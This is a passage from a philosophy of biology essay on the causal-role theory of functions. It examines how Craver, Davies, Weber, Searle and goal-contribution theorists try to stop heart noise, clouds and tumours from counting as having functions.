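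Franklin-Hall writes about explanation, but her criticism also applies to functions because, on Craver's account, whatever belongs in a mechanistic explanation has a role function. So far, the liberality of Cummins's definition has come from our freedom to choose the containing system and the target capacity. She shows that we are also free to choose how to divide the system into parts, so an arbitrary slice of a heart could have a function too. Simon's idea limits how we divide the system, but not which capacity we choose to explain.

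### Noise, disease and clouds

Craver allows that the heart's noise can have a function, since it may be relevant to some other mechanism. In his example, a doctor, a stethoscope and a patient's heart together form a mechanism for detecting illness, and the heart's contribution is its noise. He also mentions that the sound of a heartbeat may play a role in the development of hearing before birth. In Craver's view, the claim that the heart is for making noises sounds absurd only because we can't readily think of a mechanism in which the noise matters. Once we have thought of one, "often with some contortion", the claim no longer sounds absurd.

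Shahmohammadi and colleagues' explanation of the heart's sounds easily counts as mechanistic by Wimsatt's tests, since we could not swap a valve for the wall of an artery and expect the same sounds. The valve's unwanted function of making the blood vibrate satisfies Craver's conditions as well as Cummins's.

Craver writes that heart disease, high blood pressure, irregular heartbeat and hardening of the arteries also have mechanisms at several levels. He rejects William Bechtel's suggestion that an account of such hierarchies should consider whether a system is adapted to its environment, because a containing mechanism may be destructive, or of a kind to which the idea of adaptation does not apply. So the disrupted receptors in myasthenia gravis can have a role in causing paralysis, provided that researchers can describe how they fit into the process.

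Craver's treatment of broken parts also depends on a choice of mechanism. Like Amundson and Lauder, he identifies a broken organ by its structure. He then assigns a broken kidney the role that kidneys have in the mechanism we are considering. This mechanism may be the way the system generally works, the way it "preferably works", or whatever healthy or diseased mechanism we want to understand. A kidney that cannot filter can therefore still have the function of filtering, but only relative to the mechanism we take as the standard, and nothing in the idea of a mechanism makes the healthy one the right choice.

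Clouds also meet Craver's demand for mechanistic organisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives the greenhouse effect as an example of a mechanism. The sun radiates energy, the earth absorbs it and gives off heat, and gases in the atmosphere trap some of that heat. The water cycle has the same sort of organisation. Wind cannot take the place of rain, and no rain would fall if the vapour never cooled. Clouds therefore have a role in watering the soil, which is to make rain, and in Craver's weak sense that is what they are for.

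Defining a mechanism as a structure that performs a function, as Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen do, could exclude clouds. But this definition would be circular in an account that uses mechanisms to define functions. A minimal definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as broadly adopted, avoids the circle by requiring only parts whose activities and interactions are organised so as to be responsible for some phenomenon. The phenomenon need not be a function, so mechanisms that serve no end can count.

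The remaining problem is that we can choose target capacities at will, and Craver's account only partly limits this choice. Mere sums, mere correlations and the way the pieces of a jigsaw puzzle lie together have no mechanisms, so nothing has a role function relative to them. But we can still choose freely among capacities that do have mechanisms. Craver writes that a hierarchy of mechanisms "tops off" in some activity that we want to understand, build, control or predict. He accepts that functions therefore depend on a perspective, a view he defended at greater length in 2013. Franklin-Hall agrees, saying that the behaviour to be explained is not given by the world and that we have to pick it out.

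Craver cannot remove this freedom by looking more closely at the mechanisms, because we cannot say where a mechanism begins and ends until we know which phenomenon it is a mechanism for. The same heart, blood and valves belong to one mechanism if we ask how oxygen reaches the tissues and to another if we ask what a doctor hears through a stethoscope.

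## Does Davies's restriction to hierarchical systems succeed?

Paul Sheldon Davies answers the liberality objection by appealing to the fact that the capacity determines the system. In *Norms of Nature* (2001) he argues that functions are just effects that help a system exercise some more general capacity, whatever the system's history. He agrees with Cummins on this but, like Craver, finds Cummins's measures too vague. He therefore asks what kind of system has the capacities, rather than comparing the capacities themselves.

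Davies (2014), in *Functions*, a review of a later collection of essays, says that his theory avoids the counterexamples by means of two requirements:

1. The system must be hierarchically organised.
2. The analyst must specify the mechanisms in the system that implement its capacities.

Bourgeois (2014), in *Purpose and Design in Organisms and Artifacts*, quotes the definition of a hierarchical system from Davies's book. What such a system can do at one level must result from "organized capacities" at a lower level, and two levels are enough. The circulatory system qualifies because it transports oxygen by means of the heart pumping blood, the valves directing its flow and the vessels carrying it.

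Craver's mechanisms have levels too, and Davies remarks that his view overlaps with Craver's. But Davies makes hierarchy a yes-or-no condition, and he argues that several of the critics' favourite examples fail it. Bourgeois doubts that the condition is very demanding. Analysing a capacity means breaking it down into the capacities of parts, so any capacity we can analyse must have at least two levels.

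The second requirement excludes functions that exist only in people's beliefs. In Davies's example, a community believes, with what it regards as good reason, that praying has certain effects. If praying does not have those effects, producing them is not its function, because functions require real parts with real capacities. However, the liberality objection concerns effects that parts actually have, and scientists can often specify the mechanisms that produce them.

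### Is noise a capacity of the circulatory system?

The circulatory system is hierarchical and makes a noise, so Davies needs a further argument to exclude noise-making from the heart's functions. He argues that not every effect of a system is one of its capacities. As Bourgeois interprets him, a capacity belongs to a system only if all the system's components contribute to it. The capillaries help to deliver oxygen but are presumably silent. The noise therefore comes from the heart, the arteries and the blood, which Davies describes as a small aggregate of noisemakers inside the circulatory system. Since noise-making is not a capacity of the whole circulatory system, an analysis of that system cannot count it as a function of the heart.

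This rule goes beyond anything in Craver, but it does not clearly exclude the heart's noise. A part can contribute to a sound without making one, just as a valve contributes to pumping without pumping. The small vessels resist blood flow and so help maintain the arterial pressure that shuts the aortic valve. This is one reason Shahmohammadi and colleagues needed a model of the whole circulation to simulate heart sounds. The parts that make the noise are also not an aggregate by Wimsatt's tests.

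Bourgeois points out that even if Davies is right about the capillaries, we can define a smaller system. Just as we identify the circulatory system as the parts that together circulate the blood, we can identify a sound-producing system as the parts that together produce heart sounds. All its components then contribute to the sounds, and the heart has a function in that system.

Davies allows that the heart would have the function of making noise if the noise contributed to some higher capacity. He might mean only that the heart's vibrations must contribute to the sound of the whole sound-producing system, which they do. Or he might mean that the sound of the whole system must contribute to something higher still. The second reading would exclude ordinary heart sounds, but Bourgeois observes that it would turn Davies's theory into one that treats functions as contributions to some privileged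 end, a kind of theory Cummins rejected.

### Can a causal-role account absorb selected effects?

Davies also argues that selected-effect functions are just one kind of causal-role function. He defended this thesis in *The Nature of Natural Norms* (2000), and it is the basis of his claim that there is only one true theory of functions. He treats a whole population as the containing system and its capacity to evolve over a certain period as the target capacity.

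Suppose the hares in a valley become faster over fifty generations because foxes catch the slower ones. Davies would divide the population into hares with traits that cause them to leave more offspring and hares without those traits. The difference in reproduction between the two groups explains how the population evolves. The analyst then looks within the more successful group for the traits that made it successful, and then for the organs responsible for those traits.

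| Containing system | Target capacity | Part or trait | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The population | Becoming faster over the generations | The faster hares | Leaving more offspring than the slower ones |
| A faster hare | Leaving more offspring | Its running speed | Escape from foxes |
| The hare's running apparatus | Keeping up a high speed | The circulatory system | Plenty of oxygen for the muscles |
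| The circulatory system | Delivering that oxygen | A strong heart | Pumping |

In this analysis, the function of a strong heart is to pump, which is also the effect that selection favoured. The heart's noise has no function, because it did not help any hare to escape. Davies can therefore draw the same distinction between pumping and thumping as Millikan and Neander, without recognising a second kind of function.

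But the analysis excludes the noise only because the capacity it analyses is evolution by natural selection. If we analyse how the same hares produce heart sounds, the noise has a function again. Bringing selected effects under his account gives Davies one analysis that separates functions from other effects as biologists want, but many other analyses still fail to do so.

The population analysis can also assign functions that a selected-effect account would not. The hares became faster partly because slow ones died young, so the weak hearts of the slow hares contributed to the change. Davies tells analysts to focus on the successful group to find the parts that contributed positively, but the unsuccessful group is also a component of the system. He accepts a similar result in reply to an objection from Mohan Matthen about the narwhal, a whale whose tusk may attract mates but slows the animal.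 Very large tusks may have made their owners lose fights over mates, which would have stopped tusks from growing ever larger. Davies suggests that slowing the animal could therefore have a function in keeping the population in equilibrium. Bourgeois objects that the tusk would then have the function of selecting against itself.

Davies regards this extra breadth as an advantage, and gives another example, in which chance events cancel the effects of selection for several generations. In the valley, floods might happen to drown enough of the faster hares to keep the population's average speed the same. One can analyse the population's capacity to stay unchanged and assign functions to the components responsible. Davies concludes that functions do not require selection. A defender of selected effects need not accept this, since anyone who doubts that causal roles are enough for functions will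 see the example as another case where the account assigns unwanted functions.

Davies's better example, which he takes from an essay by Wimsatt, is the basic features of body plans. Arthropods such as insects and crabs are unlikely to evolve internal skeletons, because so much of their development depends on having an external one. Davies infers that selected-effect accounts explain little about such deep-seated traits, whereas causal-role accounts apply to them easily. But he also says that mutations serious enough to disrupt these traits would probably kill the organism. That is purifying selection, so a defender of a selected-effect account can still say that selection maintains the traits for what they do.

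Glenn Parsons, in a review of *Norms of Nature*, replies that Davies's analysis is compatible with pluralism even if it works. Davies answers in his 2014 review that pluralism makes sense only if the two theories are genuine competitors, and that a redundant theory is not a genuine competitor. Parsons's argument is stronger. Whales are a kind of mammal, but biologists still need the word "whale", and they may likewise need a term for the causal roles that selection favoured. To show that we should abandon selected-effect functions, Davies needs to find something wrong with them.

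### Can a heart malfunction?

Davies objects to selected functions mainly because they come with norms. Millikan and Neander hold that a diseased heart is supposed to pump even when it cannot. Davies denies that natural parts are ever supposed to do anything, so for him a heart that cannot pump is not malfunctioning. Craver, by contrast, allows that a broken kidney keeps the function of filtering relative to a healthy mechanism.

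Davies first argues that a history of selection cannot create a norm. A naturalist, who believes only in properties that science can study, should want to know which causal properties of the history could produce one. Davies finds no answer, and concludes that selected-effect theorists must believe in abstract "offices" or "roles" that organs occupy and that cause nothing. Parsons calls this a non sequitur. On the selected-effect account, having a function *is* having a certain history, so it makes no sense to ask how the history produces the function.

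Parsons is right about the word "produce", but we can still ask why having ancestors that pumped should mean that a heart is *supposed* to pump. Ed Brandon, in another review titled *Norms of Nature*, thinks Davies has at least challenged Millikan and others to say what kind of norm could come from differences in reproduction.

The second argument claims that selected-effect theories cannot allow for malfunction even on their own terms. Davies (2000), in *Malfunctions*, had already challenged the claim that past success sets a standard for descendants that cannot perform. The book's version, as Parsons and Brandon report it, has these steps:

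1. A heart can malfunction only if it has a function.
2. It has a selected-effect function only if it belongs to a type that selection favoured for some effect.
3. What defines such a type is the effect that selection favoured, which for hearts is pumping.
4. A heart that cannot pump therefore does not belong to the type.
5. It therefore has no selected-effect function and cannot malfunction.

Brandon explains that Davies distinguishes a broad category of hearts that vary and two narrower categories within it, one that selection favoured and one that it did not. When we call a heart defective, we place it in the broad category, but the history that supposedly creates the norm concerns only the favoured one. Brandon adds that a heart that cannot pump may well belong to the category that selection did not favour. He doubts that this tells us what the heart ought to do, and suspects that any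 such norm comes from our own interests.

Parsons rejects the move from step 3 to step 4. For selection to have favoured hearts for pumping, many hearts must have helped their owners survive by pumping, but not every heart must have been able to pump. This objection seems correct. Millikan's definition shows how a heart that cannot pump could still be a heart, because it classifies an organ by the earlier organs it was copied from, and a copy can be faulty.

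Davies also has to explain why people are so sure that organs malfunction. His explanation follows David Hume, who traced our belief in necessary connections between causes and effects to habits of expectation. We have seen many hearts pump and have begun to understand the system they belong to, so we expect the next heart to pump. When it does not, we say that it has malfunctioned. Parsons finds this explanation disappointing because Davies hardly develops it, and similar accounts of causation had to be developed a great deal to be plausible. One difficulty is that expectations change with experience. Brandon mentions that every member of a species might begin to malfunction. If all hares went blind, we would soon stop expecting hares to see, but a vet would still say that something was wrong with their eyes.

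Bourgeois notes that doctors routinely treat organs as malfunctioning, and that on a view like Davies's, which gives up malfunction, they would need some other basis for saying so. Engineers would have the same problem with machines, but Davies explicitly leaves the functions of artifacts, which involve people's intentions, for another occasion. Bourgeois also describes a healthy heart in a patient whose circulation has stopped because of a blood clot. If the system can no longer deliver oxygen, the heart loses its function relative to that capacity even though it is healthy. Davies could reply that the blocked system still has the capacity, just as sugar is still soluble when it is dry, but he would then have to say how much damage a system can take before it loses a capacity.

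### Clouds, salt and tumours

Davies says that clouds have no function in the water cycle because it is "a mere cycle", not a hierarchical system. According to Brandon, he says the same of the seasons, and contrasts them with the menstrual cycle. Davies also denies that disturbing Neptune's orbit is a function of Uranus, since the solar system has the wrong sort of organisation. He is probably right about the planets. The total pull on Neptune at any moment is the sum of the pulls of the other bodies, so there is very little organisation to describe.

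The water cycle, by contrast, has at least three levels, and meteorologists can specify the mechanisms at each of them. It keeps soil moist through evaporation, wind and rain, which have to occur in a certain order. A cloud in turn makes rain because vapour condenses into droplets on specks of dust, and the droplets merge or freeze until they are heavy enough to fall. The menstrual cycle differs in that the ovaries and the brain regulate each other through hormones, but Davies's definition of a hierarchy does not mention regulation. If he added it, he would still have to accept functions in the carbon cycle, which tends to correct changes in the earth's temperature.

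Davies's treatment of salt makes it even harder to exclude clouds. He accepts that we can analyse how salt dissolves by citing the functions of its constituents, because a salt crystal is hierarchical "in some minimal sense". Bourgeois suggests what these functions might be. Relative to the capacity to dissolve, the bonds between the sodium and chloride ions would have the function of breaking when water molecules pull on them. If a salt crystal has enough organisation for functions, the water cycle surely does too. Davies admits that functions are everywhere on his view, since even simple objects have molecules that give rise to their higher-level capacities, but he does not regard this as an objection. Brandon comments that Davies is more promiscuous about functions than most people would be.

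The heart's contribution to an animal's weight tests a different part of the account. Every part of the animal adds to its weight, so weight satisfies the rule that all components must contribute. Only the word "organized" in the definition of a hierarchy excludes it, and Wimsatt's tests are a better guide than Davies's account to what that word requires.

A growing tumour meets both requirements. Some of its cells release signals that attract new blood vessels, the vessels bring oxygen, and the oxygen allows more cells to divide. Each of these steps depends on molecules inside the cells, and cancer researchers study the mechanisms. Attracting blood vessels is therefore a function of the signals, relative to the tumour's capacity to grow. When a tumour evolves resistance to a drug, Davies can also apply his population analysis, with cells in place of hares. A selected-effect account that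 recognises selection among cells may also have to accept the functions that this population analysis identifies, but functions relative to the tumour's growth do not depend on any history of selection.

Other harmful effects also qualify. According to Bourgeois, nothing in the theory prevents someone from saying that the function of a broken leg is to immobilise the animal. Davies might answer that immobility is not a capacity of the whole animal, because many of the animal's organs contribute nothing to it. But we could then limit the system to the leg and the muscles that can no longer move it, as we limited it to the sound-producing system in the case of the noise.

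The rule about whole systems seemed likely to help most with target capacities chosen at will. Bourgeois points out that under this rule each system would have only one or a few characteristic capacities, so we would no longer be free to choose a system's capacity once we had chosen the system. Craver offers no such limit. But we must already have a capacity in mind to identify the system, so anyone who wants to analyse an odd capacity can choose a system to suit it. Davies insists that functions relative to a capacity would exist even if there were no minds, but this would be as true of functions relative to heart sounds as of functions relative to circulation.

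## Can a science's interests decide which capacities count?

Craver and Davies limit which systems can have parts with functions, but both leave us free to choose which capacity to explain. Some philosophers think a discipline's explanatory interests determine this choice. Physiologists want to know how the body distributes oxygen, and the heart contributes to this by pumping. If these philosophers are right, the heart's function in physiology is to pump, and critics cannot produce extra functions just by thinking up odd things to explain.

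The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Griffiths in which a piece of dirt gets stuck in a pipe and works as a one-way valve. The dirt helps to control the flow of liquid, but it seems odd to call this its function. According to the encyclopedia, Cummins's reply is that no effect is a genuine function in an absolute sense, because what matters is which capacity researchers want to explain. His 1975 paper relies on researchers' interests less than this suggests, since he meant his three measures to rule out trivial analyses whatever anyone wanted to know. But those measures don't rule out the heart's noise, so the question remains whether the actual interests of scientists do better.

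### Whose interests count?

The philosopher Valerie Hardcastle defended an early version of the proposal in 1999 and 2002. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* describes her account as influential and as making functions depend on a perspective. Garson groups it with theories that define a part's function as its contribution to something a research community is interested in.

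On this view, an interest is a research community's wish to explain something. A function claim can therefore be false either because the part does not contribute to the phenomenon or because no research community wants to explain the phenomenon. Suppose someone says that the heart's function is to make the left lung smaller than the right. The heart does take up some of the left lung's space, but the claim is still false if no researchers are trying to explain the difference in size. A philosopher who invents an analysis as a counterexample to Cummins is not a research community, so purely whimsical examples no longer count against his account.

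Craver (2013), in *Functions and Mechanisms*, gives a fuller version, which he calls perspectivalism. He had already argued that the top of a hierarchy of mechanisms is whatever activity we want to understand. He now adds that this activity varies between individuals, disciplines and periods of history. His main example is the NMDA receptor, a protein in the membranes of nerve cells. It lets calcium into a cell when a neighbouring cell releases the chemical glutamate and the receiving cell is already electrically excited. The calcium helps strengthen the connection between the two cells. Many neuroscientists think this strengthening helps the hippocampus form maps of an animal's surroundings, and so helps the animal find its way.

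For someone who studies spatial memory, the receptor's function is therefore its contribution to memory. But researchers have also proposed roles for the same receptor in drug addiction, chronic pain, Huntington's disease and programmed cell death. Someone who studies one of these will describe a different hierarchy and give the receptor a different function.

The interests Craver has in mind are broader than a community's wish to explain. They depend on what an observer decides is important, which may include treating a disease or building something. An engineer who wants to connect a robotic arm to a patient's brain might search for signals that could control the arm, even if evolution never favoured those signals for moving anything. Craver thinks the engineer can properly speak of the signals' function.

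Once someone has chosen what to explain, however, the facts determine which function claims are true. According to Craver, it is an empirical question whether the system behaves in the way we want to explain, whether the supposed parts and activities exist, and whether they are relevant to that behaviour. His example is the textbook criteria for calling a substance a neurotransmitter, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells. The sending cell must make the substance, store it at the right end and release enough of it when active. Applying the substance artificially should have the same effect as its natural release, and drugs that imitate or block it should have the expected effects. There must also be some way to clear it from the gap between the cells. Craver admits that some known neurotransmitters fail one or more of these criteria, but whether a substance is a neurotransmitter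 still does not depend on what researchers want.

Craver treats malfunction differently. Some NMDA receptors have mutations that stop them from working, and even healthy ones sometimes fail to open. He says that a receptor works normally when it does what the larger mechanism needs in order to work normally. The same test applies to that mechanism and to each larger one, until we reach something an observer is interested in. In his view, any claim about how an organ *ought* to work ultimately expresses our own interests or preferences. He denies that natural selection could provide such a standard, because an organ's history implies how it ought to work only if we assume that the organism or its species ought to survive.

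### Searle's noisier heart

John Searle went further in 1995, arguing that we must already value survival and reproduction to discover that the heart's function is to pump. If we thought the most important thing was to glorify God by making thumping noises, the heart's function would be to thump, and a noisier heart would be a better one. If we valued death above all else, cancer's function would be to hasten it. Critics of Cummins use the thumping heart to show that his account assigns the heart the wrong function, but Searle uses it to argue that nothing in nature makes that function wrong.

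Weber, in *How Objective Are Biological Functions?* (2017), finds two claims in this argument: that functions exist only because we value certain things, and that the language of functions adds only values to a description of causes. Weber rejects both, starting from an analysis of function claims that generalises Cummins's definition.

On Weber's analysis, a function claim states a relation between at least four things, which he writes as F(*X*, *G*, *S*, φ). It means that the function of *X*, with respect to *G* in the system *S*, is to φ. The claim is true if and only if *S*'s having *G* depends on *X*'s φ-ing. Weber calls *G* a goal state, but he does not mean that the system is striving for anything. *G* may be a capacity of an organ system, as in Cummins's account, or it may be something about a whole organism or its ancestors. If *X* is the heart and φ is pumping, the different theories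 of function correspond to different choices of *G*:

| Goal state *G* | System *S* | Kind of function |
|---|---|---|
| Blood circulation | The cardiovascular system | Causal-role |
| Fitness, or the organism's continual production of itself | The mammal | Contribution to present fitness or survival |
| The fitness in ancestors that caused selection to favour hearts | The mammal | Selected-effect |

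Weber holds that a function claim without a goal state is incomplete and so neither true nor false. In the same way, we can't say whether "the function of *X* is to regulate blood sugar" is true until we know what *X* is. In practice the context usually supplies the goal state. On this view, biologists can agree on all the other facts and still disagree about functions, as many did in the ENCODE dispute, because they may have different goal states in mind.

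The four items don't include anyone's values. If we came to value thumping above everything else, we would ask about a different goal state, and we might use "the heart's function" to make a different claim. But circulation would still depend on pumping, and our values would have changed only which truths we thought were worth knowing. Weber borrows this distinction from Philip Kitcher, who argues that only a tiny fraction of truths are scientifically significant.

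"The station is two kilometres away" is incomplete in a similar way, because it leaves out the starting point. I may choose my house because I live there, but my interests only explain why I ask about that distance. The station's position makes the answer true.

Davies relies on the same distinction when he says that causal-role functions would exist even if there were no minds. He adds that selected-effect functions are relative too, because selection favours a trait only in a particular environment, yet nobody concludes from this that selection depends on what we think.

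Weber answers Searle's second claim by arguing that functional language has a use of its own. The heart's pumping partly constitutes the circulatory system's capacity to transport oxygen, along with the vessels and the blood, but does not exactly *cause* it. Other parts may stand in other relations to a goal state, and "function" lets biologists generalise about all these relations. Weber compares it to "cause". We lose nothing by replacing "Billy caused the window to shatter" with "Billy shattered the window", but we still need a general word for what shattering, pushing and scraping have in common.

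The word "depends" in Weber's analysis creates a difficulty that Cummins had avoided. A person with two healthy kidneys does not depend on the left one. Weber acknowledges a similar problem with dialysis patients, whose kidneys still seem to have a function although a machine now filters their blood, but leaves it for another occasion. It is better to ask instead whether a part contributes to a goal state, as Cummins does, and this does not weaken the reply to Searle.

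The heart's contribution to circulation does not depend on anyone's values, but Searle may still be right that calling one heart *better* than another expresses a value. Weber's reply does not show otherwise. Weber thinks functions involve no norms, except that a part may fail to do what it is disposed to do. Craver agrees with Searle that such standards come from us.

### Can researchers create a function by taking an interest?

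Garson objects that on causal-role accounts, researchers could make causing paralysis a function of the receptors in myasthenia gravis just by studying the disease. He thinks the claim that mechanisms serve functions would then exclude nothing, because on Craver's view anyone who talks about a mechanism for drug addiction has already chosen addiction as the system's function. Garson also thinks medicine would lose a useful way of studying disease. Researchers who regard a disease as the breakdown of a mechanism that has a function can combine what they know about the causes of the disease with what they know about how the healthy mechanism works.

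Weber and Davies can answer that researchers do not create anything, because the receptors contributed to paralysis long before neurologists studied them. But this answer makes it harder to say that interests restrict functions, because that restriction depends on whether an interest helps to make a function claim true.

If a science's interests decide which capacities count, they can exclude unwanted functions. On this view, making noise was not a function of the heart before anyone wanted to explain heart sounds. But the view also implies that pumping was not a function of the heart before anyone wanted to explain circulation, and that it would stop being one if physiologists lost interest, which is hard to believe. Davies makes a related complaint about Pieter Vermaas and Wybo Houkes's theory of artifact functions, which depends on people's plans and justified beliefs. He says the theory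 explains why people accept function claims, not what functions are. He gives the example of prayer, whose believers may be wrong about its effects. This example does not count against Hardcastle's or Craver's version of the interest-based view, because both require the part to make a real contribution. But on both versions, functions still come and go with people's interests, unless those interests only determine which question we ask.

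If interests determine only which questions we ask, functions do not depend on our minds, but interests no longer restrict which capacities count. On this view, making noise was always a function of the heart with respect to heart sounds, even when nobody was interested in them. Weber accepts this. He considers the objection that his account implies infinitely many functions, and replies that they all exist but very few are scientifically interesting. He suggests that a fleeting or fragile state could hardly be a goal state, but he doesn't insist on it, and it wouldn't exclude heart sounds, which recur with every beat.

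Interests could also determine what a speaker means. In a lecture on circulation, "the heart's function is to make noise" is false, because everyone takes the lecturer to mean its function with respect to circulation. This seems to be the best use of the proposal, because it explains why the sentence is false when physiologists say it without making the heart's contribution depend on what they think. However, Cummins's definition already implies that noise-making is not a function relative to an analysis of circulation. The critics wanted to know why that analysis should take priority over an analysis of heart sounds, and the fact that physiologists usually have circulation in mind does little to answer them.

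### Do function claims have to fit together?

Weber has also tried to limit our freedom to choose the target capacity. In 2005 he criticised the idea that the choice is arbitrary and defended an enriched version of Cummins's account, in which the phenomenon that a part helps make up may also have a function. In his 2026 survey, which includes coherence among its themes, he says that causal-role functions can be objective features of organisms if we adopt "a somewhat different understanding of the interest-relativity of functions".

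If we required coherence, we would judge function claims as a group. The heart's pumping contributes to circulation, which contributes to digestion, movement and tissue repair, and these in turn support the heart. Its noise-making contributes to the sound of the chest, but that sound ordinarily contributes to nothing else in the body. A function claim would then be false if it did not fit into the best overall account of how the organism works, even if the part had the effect in question. A scientist's interests might still determine which part of that account to investigate, but not which claims belonged to it.

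Requiring function claims to fit into a coherent account would restrict them, and would rightly exclude ordinary heart noise. But the result depends on what the account covers. If it includes the doctor and the stethoscope, the noise contributes to diagnosis, which helps to keep the patient alive. The parts of a growing tumour also support one another. To exclude their functions, we would have to require an account of the patient's life rather than the tumour's, and coherence alone gives no reason to prefer the patient's. Adding that the whole set must contribute to the organism's own survival would settle the matter, but then the survival requirement, rather than coherence, would exclude most of the unwanted functions.

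### Real mechanisms and chosen functions

Someone might hope that nature makes the choice instead. If the world contains real mechanisms, perhaps the genuine functions are the ones that parts have in those mechanisms, and our interests only help us to find them. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* argues that Craver cannot take this way out, at least if real mechanisms come with real levels. The argument has four steps:

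1. To divide a system into the parts of a mechanism, we first need some idea of what the system does. Galen thought that the heart moved clean blood past waste-carrying blood, so he took its central wall to be a filter. Harvey thought of the heart as a pump, which helped him to identify the roles of its muscles.
2. What we take the system to be doing also determines which causal interactions are relevant. Craver and William Bechtel hold that causes act only within a level, so parts that interact in the relevant way must be at the same level.
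3. These interactions then determine which things belong at higher and lower levels.
4. If the system's function depends on our perspective, its levels therefore do too.

The paper's example concerns two ways in which nerve cells affect one another. In the familiar one, a cell releases chemicals that act on its neighbour, so both cells are at the same level. In the other, called ephaptic coupling, many cells fire together and produce an electromagnetic field that alters the timing of another cell's firing. The field is at a higher level than the cells that produce it, and since it acts on the other cell, that cell must be at the field's level. But one of the two cells from the first case may help produce a field that acts on the other. The two cells are then at the same level in the first explanation and at different levels in the second.

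Ephaptic coupling has some experimental support. Chiang and colleagues cut through tissue from the hippocampus so that chemical signals could not cross, and found that slow waves of activity still spread. In their computer model, the electromagnetic field explained the spread. It is still controversial whether such coupling matters much in a healthy brain, but a perspectivalist can assign it a function even if it does not.

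A selected-effect theorist might say that only chemical signalling has a proper function, because evolution favoured it for carrying information, but a perspectivalist cannot say this. The paper concludes that a perspectivalist must either accept a more substantial theory of functions or give up real hierarchies of levels. Anyone who gives up the hierarchies but still wants to be a realist about mechanisms needs some weaker constraint on how a mechanism's parts relate to its causes.

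The argument works against the idea that nature contains one preferred hierarchy, but it does not show that levels exist only in our minds. The two cells really do exchange chemicals, and one helps to produce a field that affects the other. Levels, like functions, are relative to what we are explaining, but this does not make either of them mind-dependent. Craver can probably accept this, since he says he is a perspectivalist about mechanisms as well as functions, and he thinks the world's causal structure is there whatever our perspective. He still can't use mechanisms to decide which functions are genuine, because nature contains a mechanism for each competing explanation.

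### Applying the proposal to the four test cases

The heart's noise has a function if we allow the interests of medical science. Researchers have modelled how the heart makes its sounds, and engineers have used the sounds to monitor blood pressure. Allowing only physiologists' interests wouldn't exclude the noise, because explaining how an organ makes a sound is an ordinary task for a physiologist. Hardcastle's version of the proposal excludes the noise only until a community starts to study it.

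On Craver's view, clouds have functions because meteorologists want to explain the water cycle. Critics object that nothing in the water cycle is *for* anything. Craver thinks the same is true of the body, and describes the causal structure of the world as "disenchanted and purposeless". He answers people who think selection creates purposes by citing Kenneth Schaffner's point that selection mechanisms can also explain the growth of thunderstorms, although few people would say that a thunderstorm has a function independently of anyone's perspective. Craver treats hearts and clouds alike by denying that either has a purpose of its own, which will not satisfy people who believe that hearts differ from clouds in this respect.

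Limiting functions to the capacities that interest researchers does not exclude harmful ones, because many researchers want to explain diseases. Craver regards this as an advantage. Biologists call certain genes oncogenes because of their role in causing cancer, though these genes probably survived despite that role. The example also shows that an explanatory interest is different from a value in Searle's sense. An oncologist can say what a gene does in a tumour without valuing death, and she usually wants to know so that she can stop it.

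The proposal works best against target capacities chosen at will, because a community is less likely than one person to take an interest in an arbitrary capacity. Craver gives up some of this advantage by allowing an individual observer's interests to count. Even on Hardcastle's version, communities can have strange interests, and different communities can assign different functions to the same part. To give some interests priority, we might ask why physiologists care about circulation. They would probably say that an animal dies within minutes when its circulation stops. If that is a good reason to treat circulation as special, it was already a good reason before there were any physiologists.

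## Would fixing the capacity by survival, self-maintenance or ancestry do better?

Several philosophers define functions partly in terms of survival, or something close to it. They keep Cummins's idea that a part's function is a contribution to a capacity of a containing system, but they hold that the system's needs or history, rather than the investigator's choice, determine which capacity counts.

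### Contributing to an organism's goals

Christopher Boorse has defended a goal-contribution account since 1976, on which parts have functions because they contribute to the goals of a goal-directed system. This notion of a goal comes from cybernetics, the study of control systems, and doesn't require a mind. A system has a goal if it tends towards a certain state and corrects for disturbances, as a thermostat does with temperature. For Boorse, the goals of organisms are to survive and reproduce. He also requires the contribution to be statistically normal for parts of that type, as Hundertmark, Roloff and Bellazzi explain in *Selection is Inescapable*.

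On Boorse's account, pumping is a function of the heart because hearts normally keep animals alive by pumping. Hearts normally make noise too, but the noise doesn't normally help animals survive or reproduce, so making it isn't a function. The account also handles some of the cases Cummins used against earlier proposals. The salmon's sex organs serve reproduction even though they kill the fish, and adrenalin doesn't normally help animals lose harmful fat, as long as most of them aren't overweight. Cummins's pigeons are a harder case, because if flying only wasted their energy, Boorse would have to say that it was no longer a function of their wings.

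The cybernetic idea of a goal also applies too widely. In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) repeat Mark Bedau's objection that this idea can't separate organisms and artifacts from physical systems that merely settle into equilibrium. The carbon cycle tends to correct changes in the earth's temperature, so it seems to count as goal-directed, and geological plates would then have functions. We could exclude such cases by stipulating that only the goals of organisms count.

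Corey Maley and Gualtiero Piccinini do specify this in their version. In *Teleological Functions*, Piccinini describes functions as regular contributions to the goals of organisms, performed at the rate those goals require under the circumstances. According to *Selection is Inescapable*, the goals in a newer version by Piccinini and Hanzhe Dong include survival, development, reproduction and helping others. Requiring regularity excludes lucky accidents. Rita Marley's dreadlocks may have saved her life by slowing a bullet, but hair does this far too rarely for slowing bullets to be one of its functions.

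Hundertmark and colleagues reply that frequency doesn't separate functions from accidents. At most one sperm in 300 million fertilises an egg, yet fertilising eggs is the function of sperm. Doctors often use heart sounds to diagnose illness, which helps people survive, yet most philosophers deny that making sounds is a function of the heart. Piccinini could answer that reproduction requires only one successful sperm, so the proper rate is very low. But a patient also needs heart sounds when a doctor detects a faulty valve by ear. The fact that most people never need the sounds doesn't distinguish them from functions, because most people never need their defences against a rare infection either.

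### Propensities and hidden history

In 1987 John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter proposed a different way to exclude accidents. They held that a part has a function when it gives its owner a "survival-enhancing propensity", a tendency that raises the chance of survival even if the owner never needs it. So a hedgehog's spines can have a protective function even if no predator ever attacks it. A heart's pumping clearly gives its owner such a propensity, but its noise seems not to.

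Mossio and colleagues report an objection from Peter McLaughlin. For almost any effect of a part, we can imagine a situation in which that effect would help the owner survive. For example, the sound of a heartbeat would help an unconscious man whose companions were about to bury him. The heart then has at least a slight propensity to save its owner by making noise, so making noise would count as one of its functions, along with countless other effects. Bigelow and Pargetter consider only the creature's natural habitat, where unusual situations can still arise. They could require the propensity to be strong, but they would then have to say how strong, and some defences against rare dangers might no longer count as functions.

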